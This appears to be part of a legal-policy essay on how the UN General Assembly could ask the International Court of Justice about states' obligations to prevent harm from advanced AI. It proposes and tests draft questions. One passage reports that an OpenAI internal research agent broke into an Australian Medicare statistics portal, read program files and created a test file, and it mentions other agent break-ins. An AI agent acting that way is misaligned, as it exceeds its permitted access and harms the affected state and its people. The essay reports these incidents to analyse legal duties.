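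Much of the Court's practice fits two fairly modest principles. First, it looks to the requesting body's records to decide how broad a question is. The records supported a wider question about the Alexandria office and a narrow one about strikes. For Kosovo they contained very little about the question's scope, so the Court kept to the text. Second, it refuses to let the requesting body settle a disputed fact that affects the answer, as in the 1982 case and in the dispute over who issued Kosovo's declaration of independence. These principles don't explain why the Court treated the World Health Organization more strictly in 1996 than it treated the committee in 1982, or why the mention of small islands counted for so little in the climate opinion.

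The International Court of Justice has left itself room for such exceptions. In paragraph 57 of the strike opinion, it said only that it "may depart" from the wording of an inadequate question, without explaining when it should. The records are probably the best guide to what it will do, but not a reliable one.

Some of the disagreement is about what the Court is for. *The Court and its Multiple Constituencies* argues that a reader's verdict on the Kosovo opinion depends on whether they see the Court as an organ of the United Nations, a body that helps to settle disputes, or an institution on which the wider international community relies. Pellet wanted the Court to advise the Assembly on the question asked, while Simma wanted an opinion more useful to international law. They could agree on how the Court handled the question and still disagree about whether it did well.

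### What five cases cannot show

These five requests are a small and unusual selection. They are interesting largely because people argued about their wording, so they probably make wording look more important than it usually is. They also cannot show how often the Court changes a question, or how often a change affects the result.

Few similar cases are available for comparison. Hofbauer (2023), in *Not Just a Participation Trophy*, counted 28 requests to the Court by early 2023. She classified only two as traditional public interest litigation, brought mainly for the international community at large, and one of those was the World Health Organization's failed request. She left out Kosovo because particular groups had their own legal interests at stake. The climate request looks like a third example, but three cases are still too few to establish a pattern.

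A bigger problem is that politics influenced the wording in every case. Serbia wrote a short question at least partly to win votes, and the governments in the ILO dropped a question that might have lost them some. The climate sponsors needed a text that large emitters would not block. The same pressures also affected what states argued in The Hague, and perhaps how boldly the judges felt able to answer. Some alternative texts that seem better would never have reached the Court.

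## Which legal duties a question on dangerous AI could ask about

A question can ask the International Court of Justice to apply existing law to a new subject, but the question itself cannot create new law. As of December 2026, no treaty bans or limits the development of advanced AI systems in general. Here, "advanced AI systems" means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. International law has no settled definition of the term.

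The nearest thing to such a treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Its parties undertake to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires them to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but not to impose one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that the Convention does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. The European Union's AI Act goes further and fines developers for prohibited systems, but it is regional legislation. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) called the Act the closest analogue to a proposed multilateral treaty on artificial general intelligence.

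The Court would therefore have to rely on general rules. Without an AI treaty, states could hardly repeat the *lex specialis* argument that some made in the climate case. But the Court would also have no agreed goal, such as the 1.5°C limit, and states that opposed regulation could invoke the *Lotus* presumption. To answer them, the Court would need a general duty that already covers AI.

### What the United Nations has done about AI

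The General Assembly's resolutions do not supply such a duty. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted by consensus a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. *The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution* notes that this resolution covers only non-military uses, and that a Chinese-sponsored follow-up in July was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. This is of limited help because it leaves open which matters international law governs.

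Resolution 79/325 later created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every state. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in their statements. The shared theme was access to the technology.

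On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres is stepping down after ten years, so he will not oversee this work to its end (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

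No government or United Nations body appears to have proposed asking the Court for an advisory opinion on AI. The closest precedent is probably the request for an opinion on climate change, which United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ* describes as an attempt to address "a systemic global challenge".

### The duty to prevent transboundary harm

The duty of due diligence is the strongest candidate. It is part of customary law, and UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* traces it to arbitrations of 1928 and 1941. The 1941 case, *Trail Smelter*, concerned fumes from a smelter in Canada that damaged land in the United States. The tribunal held Canada responsible although a private company ran the smelter.

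The duty applies to AI developers in the same indirect way, because their home state must take reasonable care to control them. Luo (2026) suggests that states could do this partly through cloud providers, which can identify customers, keep records and cut off access. The providers' duties would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, what was known about the risk and how much control the provider had. This would help more with a dangerous customer than with a developer that fails to supervise its own agents, because the developer is best placed to see what those agents do.

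The main objection is that the duty grew out of environmental cases and may not cover harm done through computer networks. UNIDIR reports that states have accepted due diligence in cybersecurity as part of a voluntary framework, and that only some consider it binding. If states deliberately made it voluntary, the Court would need a good reason to find it legally binding.

The Court has one non-environmental precedent of its own, the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, in which it held Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. Albania had failed to warn the ships, and the Court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. That principle is not limited to pollution or mines. But "knowingly" is a more demanding test than the one in the climate opinion, where a foreseeable risk of significant harm was enough.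 The Court would probably find that some duty applies to AI, at least where the likely harm is physical, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid. It is much less certain whether stolen data or financial losses would count.

A drafter would also need to be careful with the phrase "due diligence". As Verfassungsblog points out, this is a standard for judging how a state carries out some other obligation. If the Assembly asked only whether states must exercise due diligence over AI, the Court would still have to identify the obligation that this standard applies to.

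### State sovereignty

States must also respect each other's sovereignty. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), by Tsvetelina van Benthem on EJIL: Talk!, applies this rule to AI, drawing on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert restatement of the law on cyber operations. According to the Manual, one state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government.

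This duty does not cover private developers unless their conduct is attributable to a state, for example because the state directed it. If a private company's AI agent breaks into a foreign ministry, that alone does not put the company's home state in breach.

Even for a state's own systems, the rule has two difficulties. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace or only a principle behind other rules. Britain has rejected a separate rule. Van Benthem also asks what happens if a state deploys an AI model for its own defence and the model interferes with another country without its operators' knowledge. If a violation requires intent, this may not be one. An opinion could usefully settle both points, but they would matter mainly for AI that governments use themselves.

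### The duty to cooperate

The duty to cooperate has a basis in the United Nations Charter, and in 2025 the Court treated it as part of customary environmental law. Le Moli's *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (2026) summarises the duty as one of continuous cooperation in good faith. C2ES's *Cooperation Is Not a Choice* (2026) also describes cooperation on climate as an obligation.

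An earlier case gives a better idea of what this might require for AI. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court in Hamburg, to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The Tribunal declined, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks and work out ways of dealing with them. An equivalent duty for AI would require governments to warn each other about dangerous capabilities and give prompt notice of incidents. It would not bind developers directly, but governments might need to make companies report to them to get this information.

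Opponents would say that the duty requires little by itself, since states can meet, exchange views and agree on nothing without breaking it. The disarmament duty the Court found in 1996 rested on a treaty promise to negotiate, and no treaty contains such a promise about AI. It therefore seems that the Court could recognise duties to report and to warn, but not a duty to conclude an AI treaty.

### The right to life and the precautionary principle

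Druzin and colleagues make a more ambitious argument, that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

The article begins with a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Experts disagree about the probability, but the article treats it as generally accepted that the risk is above zero. The precautionary principle deals with uncertain risks like this. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage.

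The article next extends the principle beyond the environment, citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, a World Trade Organization agreement on food safety and the case law of the European Union's courts. It then argues that precaution requires states to act, rather than just permitting them to. Its best authority is a 2011 advisory opinion in which the Hamburg tribunal's seabed chamber linked precaution to due diligence and said that states must act on "plausible indications of potential risks".

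The last duty comes from the right to life, which Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, says that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies as a result. European judges have applied a similar duty to a rubbish tip and a reservoir near people's homes. They expect governments to license, supervise and regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private. On this view, a state must do the same with AI companies, although human rights law does not bind the companies themselves.

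Each step has some support, but several are too weak for the conclusion. The article itself cites most of the contrary authorities. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general or customary principle. Many of the health cases show only that a government may restrict a product when scientists disagree about it. The states in those cases wanted to regulate and were defending themselves against trade rules, so the cases do not show that a state breaks the law by choosing not to regulate.

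The human rights cases have a similar problem. In cases about protecting a particular person from attack, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk". The rubbish tip and the reservoir instead threatened everyone nearby, but both were familiar hazards. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution only in connection with the environment, and its comments do not bind states or the Court. The article also relies on *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, in which Torres Strait islanders complained about rising seas, to show that a threat 10 to 15 years away can engage the right to life. The Committee considered that threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act.

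The climate opinion, published the same year as the article, weakens the article's argument by giving little support to a free-standing duty of precaution, but helps it by not accepting uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The argument would be sounder if it rested on the duty to prevent harm and used precaution to explain how much evidence a state needs before that duty applies. The right to life could then support the argument, and would also cover people inside the state concerned, whom the duty to prevent transboundary harm leaves out.

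Critics also object that precaution would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. They argue that these benefits are certain while extinction is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good answer to the claim that precaution is irrational, but it does not settle what a government should do. The article leaves the form of regulation to later work. It makes a reasonable case that states must assess the risk and have some system for supervising developers, but it comes nowhere near establishing that they must stop development.

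### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

A real case shows how these duties would work. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

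OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public, and staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company said it had found no sign that the model reached patient records. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident unacceptable and ordered an urgent review. He also raised it in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

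The United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, so it is the home state. Under the duty to prevent harm, the first issue is what it knew or should have known by June 2026. It would not need to have known about this agent or this portal, as long as there was a foreseeable risk that agents with internet access would break into foreign systems and cause significant harm. The United States could say that little was public by then. OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring, but the press reported it only in September, and the widely publicised break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened in July. Australia could reply that a careful government looks for such information itself rather than waiting for press reports. That reply is arguable for June 2026 and would be much stronger for a similar breach today.

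The second issue is what the home state should have done. Reasonable measures might have included requiring developers to test agents before giving them open access to the internet, monitor them while they run and report break-ins within days. The United States and OpenAI both seem capable of carrying out their part of these measures. Monitoring matters most here because OpenAI took almost two months to find out what its agent had done.

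Even so, Australia would probably lose an argument based on this duty, because the harm was small. The portal held non-sensitive information, and investigators had found no evidence that the agent took personal data. Australia would have to rely on the risk, arguing that an agent able to break into this server could have broken into a more important one. The climate opinion's focus on risk gives that argument some support, but a court would want evidence of the agent's abilities, and OpenAI holds most of it.

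Of the other duties, the right to life adds nothing because the breach threatened nobody's life. A claim based on sovereignty fails because nothing suggests that the agent acted for the American government. If a government agency had been running the agent, Australia would have a serious complaint, and its outcome would depend largely on the answer to van Benthem's question about intent.

The duty to cooperate fits best. OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting the breach before it told anyone in Australia. If the United States had required companies to report such incidents and had a channel for passing them on, Australia could have fixed the hole in August. It is uncertain whether the law already requires such a system, so an opinion would help. Australia's handling shows that the receiving state needs a working channel too.

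Compensation would be hard to obtain under any of these duties. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that researchers have studied how to prevent AI harm far more than who is liable for it afterwards, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

### The evidence the Court would have

In the climate case, the Court could rely on undisputed reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Le Moli notes that the Court also drew on the World Health Organization's findings.

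AI has no equivalent yet. The best-known assessment is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in January 2025. Governments nominated advisers, but independent experts decided its content, so a state could reject its findings without contradicting anything it had approved. In that first edition, experts disagreed sharply about the possibility that humans lose control of AI, with some considering it implausible and others likely. The United Nations now has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Guterres says gives all countries the same evidence. The AI panel is very new, whereas the climate panel has been publishing assessments since 1990.

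This affects some risks much more than others. If the Assembly asked about extinction, participants would contest the facts, and the Court might say that it could not reach a conclusion, as it did about extreme self-defence in 1996. The danger of agents breaking into computer systems is far easier to prove, because a government would find it hard to deny a risk that its own companies had admitted. OpenAI confirmed the Medicare breach, and in September 2026 its competitor Anthropic reported a fourth incident involving an early version of its model Claude.

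Developers also hold most of the evidence about what their unreleased systems can do. In 1995, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry argued in dissent that the burden of proof should shift to the state causing the danger, because it has the information. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to AI by requiring developers to show that a product is safe before selling it. However, in a 2010 judgment on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the Court said that a precautionary approach to their treaty did not reverse the burden of proof.

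Before going to The Hague, the sponsors of a request could seek a finding by the United Nations panel on cross-border incidents and ask the Assembly to welcome it without a vote. A finding welcomed in this way would be much harder for states to dispute than a report by outside experts. But it might take a year or two to get, and by then the AI systems would have changed.

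## Draft questions on dangerous AI tested against the precedents

A government that wanted the Court's advice on AI would have to put a draft resolution before the General Assembly. No government appears to have published one, so the five questions below are illustrations. The first borrows its wording from the 1994 nuclear weapons request, and the second from Serbia's question on Kosovo.

1. "Is the development of superintelligent AI in any circumstance permitted under international law?"
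2. "Is the release of [a named system] in accordance with international law?"
3. "What are the obligations of States to prevent significant transboundary harm from advanced AI systems developed or operated under their jurisdiction or control?"
4. Draft 3, followed by "What legal consequences follow under these obligations for States that have caused such harm by their acts and omissions?"
5. "Does the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm apply to the development of advanced AI systems by private companies?"

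The Court would very probably answer any of the draft questions. Careless drafting would not prevent it from answering, since the Court repeated in paragraph 41 of its climate opinion that an unclear question requires interpretation but does not remove jurisdiction. The table shows how each draft would probably fare.

| Test | 1. Superintelligence | 2. Named system | 3. Obligations | 4. Obligations and consequences | 5. Private companies |
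|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a "no prohibition" answer | Very high | High | Low | Low | Low, but a plain "no" is possible |
| Disputed facts | Whether such AI is possible and how dangerous it is | What the system did and who knew | Few | Who caused the harm | Few |
| Undefined terms | "superintelligent" | "release" | "advanced AI systems" | "advanced AI systems" | "advanced AI systems" |
| Private developers | Unclear | Only through their home state | Covered | Covered | Covered, but nobody else is |
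| Development and use | Development only | Release only | Both | Both | Development only |
| Military systems | In | Depends on the system | In, unless excluded | In, unless excluded | In only if a company develops them |
| English and French | Likely to clash | "release" is hard to translate | Manageable | "acts and omissions" needs care | Manageable |
| A cautious answer | Harmful | Harmful | Useful | Useful, but adds little to draft 3 | Fairly useful |

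### The question about superintelligence

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A sponsor who agreed might hope the Court would declare that developing superintelligence is already illegal. But a campaign for a prohibition suggests that none exists yet, and the Court would not create one. In paragraph 100 of the climate opinion, it quoted its 1974 remark that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". It would probably find, as it did for nuclear weapons, that no treaty or custom specifically authorises the activity and none prohibits it.

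The sponsors would then be worse off than those of 1994. After finding no specific ban on nuclear weapons, the Court turned to humanitarian law and, on that basis, called their use generally unlawful. Humanitarian law governs the conduct of war, so it would hardly apply to a company training a model in a data centre. The duty to prevent transboundary harm is more relevant, but it requires states to take care over a dangerous activity without making the activity itself illegal. The Court might mention that duty and then say that development is lawful if states take enough care.

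The phrase "in any circumstance" makes the sponsors' task even harder. To answer "no", the Court would have to be sure that every conceivable project is unlawful, including one run jointly by many governments under strict safeguards. A translator would also have to choose, as in 1994, between a French text that means "in every circumstance" and one that means "in even a single circumstance".

The word "superintelligent" would also need a definition. In the climate case the Court took its definitions of "climate system" and "climate change" from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and checked them against the framework convention. It would find no comparable definitions for AI. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), even "artificial intelligence" has no universally agreed definition. The judges would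 have to choose a definition themselves, and participants would argue about whether any existing system meets it.

They would also argue about the danger. Even Druzin and colleagues concede that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely.

This question would help opponents of regulation, because the most probable answer would let a government tell its parliament that the World Court had found no ban on superintelligence. Changing "permitted" to "prohibited in all circumstances" would not help the sponsors, because the Court would still look for a ban and probably find none. The Court might improve the question itself, as it did in the Alexandria case, but it refused to widen the question in the Kosovo and strike cases.

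### The question about a named system

Naming a particular AI system in the question is attractive because the Court gave its most concrete advice on legal consequences when the requesting body pointed to a particular state's conduct, as with South Africa in Namibia and Israel's wall. But a company, not a state, usually releases an AI system, and international law places few direct duties on companies. The Court would probably read "in accordance with" as it did for Kosovo, look for a rule against the release, and find none. The question would also omit the better legal issue, the home state's failure to supervise the company.

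Establishing the facts would be an even bigger problem. The Court would need to know what the system can do, how the developer tested it and what the home state knew. Article 66 of the Court's Statute provides for statements from states and international organisations, so the developer could not file its own. Judges can ask participants for more information. Four did so at the end of the climate hearings, and 67 participants replied in writing. But a government has little reason to volunteer evidence against a company it wants to protect.

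The home state could also object that the Assembly was trying to settle a dispute without its consent. In 1923 the Permanent Court refused to advise on a dispute between Finland and Soviet Russia over Eastern Carelia, partly because Russia would not take part and the facts were hard to establish without it. The present Court has never refused on that ground, but a question about one country's product would give that country a good opportunity to revive the objection.

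"Release" is also a poor choice of word. It might mean selling access to a model or publishing its weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. French has several possible translations, including *diffusion* and *mise sur le marché*, which do not cover the same acts. The word would also exclude the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, an internal system that OpenAI had not released. If the Court found no violation, the developer could cite the opinion as proof that its product was legal, though it would probably have replaced that product by then.

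### The question about obligations

Draft 3 asks what obligations states have, which presupposes that they have some. This makes a bare finding of "no prohibition" unlikely. The Court could still decide that the obligations are slight, and much would depend on whether it thought the duty to prevent harm extends beyond the environment.

In paragraph 133 of the climate opinion, the Court refers to a general "no harm principle" from which it derived the environmental duty, and cites the *Corfu Channel* judgment about mines. A sponsor can argue that this general principle also applies to harm from AI.

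Opponents would reply by citing the voluntary norms that United Nations expert groups have agreed for computer networks. According to UNIDIR, the 2015 group said states should not "knowingly" allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts involving these networks. In 2021 another group added that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or someone has notified it in good faith, and that it need not monitor everything on its territory. Under this standard a government would have to do little until a victim complained.

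That would be a weak standard for AI developers. The norms deal mainly with a state that discovers someone misusing networks on its territory, whereas a state with a large AI industry can foresee some of the danger. The climate opinion's test of foreseeable risk would suit AI better. But even the weaker standard would be worth having as law, because once Australia had told the United States about an attack by an American company's AI agent, the United States would have to take reasonable steps to stop it.

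Even a cautious answer to this question would therefore be useful. It would probably start with national supervision, since due diligence calls for appropriate measures at home, as Foster explains in a working paper on the climate opinion. It might leave open how strict these measures must be, but governments could settle that by agreement.

The draft leaves out the words "under international law", which the Court relied on in the climate case to justify looking at the whole of international law. It does not make clear that a state's duties may begin while a company is still developing a system. It also makes no exception for military systems, so fewer states would vote for it.

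### Adding a question on legal consequences

The second question in draft 4 closely follows the climate request and would probably get a similar answer, setting out general rules on responsibility without naming any state. Most of those rules are already in the climate opinion, so the sponsors would risk losing votes over a question that would add little.

AI could add something new on a few points. A company registered in one country may run its models on computers in a second and sell them to a customer in a third, and an opinion could explain how responsibility divides between the three countries. General statements on such matters can be useful. Papadaki reports that the International Law Commission's rapporteur on reparation drew on the climate opinion's remarks about harm involving several responsible and several injured actors.

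The phrase "have caused such harm" is a bigger problem in a question about AI than in one about the climate. Greenhouse gases have already done great damage, but the most serious harm people fear from AI has not happened. A question limited to past harm would leave out near misses, which are the best opportunities to make states change their behavior. A better version would ask about the consequences of "a breach of these obligations".

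The climate request also has a small mismatch between its English and French texts that a sponsor should not copy. As printed by the International Court of Justice, the English refers to states that cause harm "by their acts and omissions", while the French has *actions ou omissions* ("acts or omissions"). Read strictly, the English requires both. Nobody would seriously read it that way in the climate case, but most complaints about AI would concern omissions alone.

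### The yes-or-no question about private companies

Draft 5 resembles the question on the right to strike, which produced a clear answer. It addresses the issue that matters most in practice, because private companies develop most of the leading systems. The answer should be "yes" under the climate precedent, in which the Court held that a state has its own duty to regulate companies under its jurisdiction.

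The wording is ambiguous, however. The duty binds states, and it applies to companies only in the sense that states must regulate them. An uncooperative judge could therefore say that it does not apply to companies at all. The court is more likely to give a qualified "yes", limited to cases where AI threatens the environment of another state. That answer would be correct and safe, but it would give almost no guidance on attacks on computer systems.

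The draft is also too narrow in that it leaves out government laboratories and the use of a system after development. If the Assembly removed broader wording during the negotiations, the Court might treat the deletion as deliberate, as it did in the strike case. A "no" to this question would do far more damage than a disappointing paragraph in a long answer about obligations, because it would stand alone in the operative clause.

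### A model request

The obligations question is the best starting point. The text below, again an illustration, keeps the structure of draft 3 and is meant to fill its gaps.

> *The General Assembly,*
>
> *Recalling* its resolutions 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence and 79/239 on artificial intelligence in the military domain,
>
> *Recognizing* the benefits of artificial intelligence for sustainable development and the importance of developing countries' access to it,
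>
> *Welcoming* the finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence that artificial intelligence agents have entered computer systems in other States without permission,
>
> *Noting* that private companies develop the majority of the most capable systems, and that States hold differing views on how existing international law applies to harm from these systems,
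>
> *Understanding* "advanced artificial intelligence systems" to mean the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models and the agents built on them,
>
> *Emphasizing* that this request concerns neither the responsibility of any particular State nor the conduct of hostilities,
>
> *Requests* the International Court of Justice to give an advisory opinion on this question:
>
> "Having particular regard to the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, the duty of due diligence, the duty to cooperate, the Charter of the United Nations and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, what are the obligations of States under international law to prevent significant harm to other States and their populations from the development, deployment and use of advanced artificial intelligence systems by public or private actors within their jurisdiction or control, including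 any obligations to assess those systems, to supervise their developers and operators, and to notify other States of serious incidents?"

### The preamble

A preamble can affect the scope of an opinion. The Court quoted the climate resolution's description of climate change as a challenge "of civilizational proportions" in paragraph 95, when it explained why it would read the questions broadly. In the next paragraph, it used the preamble's references to the global climate to support its view that the request had no territorial limits.

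The sponsors should keep the line about the scientific panel only if the panel has made such a finding, because the Court would check any disputed fact for itself. The panel has broader political support than one might expect. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian legal news report of 25 November, reports that the Assembly's Second Committee approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Russia may well oppose a request to the Court, but it would find it harder to dismiss the findings of a body it had asked the Assembly to support.

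The words "differing views" come from the Alexandria request, where they helped the Court work out what members really wanted to know. They would help here if opponents claimed that states had already agreed on purely voluntary norms. The line on benefits and access is mainly meant to win votes from developing countries, but it might also lead the Court to consider how much regulation a poorer state can manage.

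The definition of "advanced artificial intelligence systems" is deliberately relative, so "the most capable" will cover different systems as the technology improves. A numerical threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training, would be more exact but might be out of date before the hearings. The relative definition leaves room for argument about which systems it covers, and it could exclude a smaller model that is dangerous in one field, such as biology. A sponsor most worried about such models would need a different definition.

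Excluding the conduct of hostilities from the question is a compromise. The Assembly deals with military AI separately, and UNODA notes that it took up the subject only in 2024, after years of talks in smaller groups outside the United Nations. The Assembly's resolution on military AI already mentions the need for safeguards that include human judgment and control over the use of force. If the Court also had to consider targeting and autonomous weapons, the military powers would fight the request, and the judges might split as they did in 1996.

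Military powers have reason to be wary even of a civilian question. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* finds no direct connection between the climate opinion and cyber operations, but predicts that some states will borrow the Court's language to argue for stronger environmental protection during military activities.

But excluding all "military systems" would go too far. A hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose AI model, and a developer might put its work outside the question by signing a defence contract. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Guterres called for worldwide controls in July 2026 as powerful chips designed for civilian use moved to the battlefield. The model text therefore excludes fighting but covers the development of systems that armed forces might later use.

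### The question, phrase by phrase

The opening list directs the Court to particular rules without confining it to them. It leaves out the precautionary principle because states disagree about whether it is a rule, and the Court can use it as a guide without being asked. It also leaves out the voluntary norms on computer networks. Opponents will cite those norms anyway, but listing them would suggest that the Assembly accepts their lower standard.

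The wording "What are the obligations of States under international law" avoids both "permitted" and "prohibited", so neither side starts with the *Lotus* presumption in its favour. It assumes that some obligations exist, which is fairly safe because participants in the climate case generally agreed on the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm.

The verb "prevent" matches the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities. Article 3, which UNIDIR quotes, requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. The climate request was instead about obligations "to ensure the protection" of the climate. The French text has *en ce qui concerne la protection*, which means "concerning the protection" and sounds much less demanding. "Prevent" and *prévenir* are closer in meaning.

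The word "prevent" carries a legal risk. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. If the Court applied that reasoning to AI, a government could ignore a reckless developer without breaching any duty of prevention until harm occurred. The closing words about assessing systems, supervising developers and reporting incidents are there mainly because a state can fail to do any of these things before there is any harm.

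"Significant harm" would exclude minor incidents, probably including the Medicare breach if nothing worse had been likely. The established duty includes that threshold, so if a sponsor deleted "significant", the Court might think the Assembly was asking for new law. The obvious French wording is *dommages significatifs*, which the climate request uses.

The question refers to harm "to other States and their populations" instead of "transboundary harm". In the climate case, some participants argued that the duty covers only direct harm from one state to another, and naming the victims makes that argument a little harder to make. The phrase also covers a catastrophe that affects everyone, but it leaves out people in the state where the developer is based. Human rights law governs their protection, and many governments would resist a question about how they regulate companies to protect their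 own citizens. The reference to the Covenant would still allow the Court to address these people.

"Development, deployment and use" makes clear that duties may arise at each stage. "Deployment" would cover an agent that a company runs only internally. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a report by the United Nations human rights office that also lists designing, procuring and selling AI. A longer list is more complete, but each extra word gives delegates something else to bargain over. In French, "development" would be more safely translated as *mise au point* than as *développement*, which in United Nations documents often means economic development.

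"Public or private actors" covers government laboratories, universities and individuals as well as companies. They must be "within their jurisdiction or control". The "or" is important because a government could then have duties concerning a foreign company that runs its models in data centres on that government's territory. The Court's 1996 formula was "jurisdiction and control", but paragraph 95 of its climate opinion refers to actors within a state's "jurisdiction or effective control". Placing the draft's phrase after "actors" avoids confusion with the AI field's use of "control", which often means a developer's technical ability to direct a model's behaviour.

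Finally, "any" in "including any obligations" means that the Assembly does not claim such obligations exist. The Court could reject one of the three obligations and confirm the others. It could also ignore the list, as it more or less ignored the reference to specially affected states in the climate request, but three concrete duties are harder to ignore than an adjective like "specially affected".

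### Narrow or broad

A narrow question is more likely to get a clear answer, as the one on the right to strike did, but a broad one, like the climate request, is more likely to pass because each government can find its own concerns in it.

For AI, the choice depends on what states disagree about. If they all accepted that a duty exists, it would make sense to ask only what it requires. If they disagreed only about whether it exists, a yes-or-no question would be better. At present both points are open. A sponsor could ask two questions, with the second beginning "if so", but the answer to the second would then depend on a separate vote on the first. A single question asking what obligations states have lets judges who are unsure how far the duty extends still join in describing its core.

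The model request is therefore fairly broad about the law and narrow about the subject. It leaves out employment, copyright, discrimination and disinformation, which would lose it some support because many governments care more about those than about runaway agents. But if it included them, the Court would probably write a paragraph on each and very little on what a government must do about a dangerous developer.

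### Asking through an agency

A sponsor without a majority in the General Assembly might consider going through a UN agency. The Assembly has authorised UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to request opinions on questions within their fields, and both already work on AI. UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, and the ITU runs the annual AI for Good summit.

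If either agency asked the model question, the Court would probably refuse to answer, for the reasons it gave the World Health Organization. UNESCO deals with education, science and culture, and the ITU with telecommunications. A general question about preventing harm from AI goes well beyond both fields. UNESCO could cite its Recommendation as evidence of its practice, but that document is not binding, and the Court might say that an agency can promote ethical principles without knowing what international law requires. Hofbauer notes that in a 2017 order on reparations for the destruction of historic buildings in Timbuktu, the International Criminal Court recognised UNESCO as representing the international community. That recognition reflects UNESCO's standing in matters of heritage but does not widen its powers.

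Each agency could safely ask about its own rules. UNESCO's constitution requires members to report on the action they have taken on its recommendations, so UNESCO could ask what members must report about AI. The ITU's constitution requires members to safeguard telecommunication channels within their jurisdiction, so the ITU might ask whether this means protecting networks from AI agents that disrupt them. That question has some practical value and, like the right-to-strike request, would concern the agency's own treaty. But it would not cover an agent that quietly steals data without disrupting the network.

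Going through an agency would not make the politics much easier either, because both agencies have nearly as many members as the General Assembly. The United States, home to several leading AI developers, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. Its departure might make a majority easier to find, but it would make the opinion easier for Washington to ignore.

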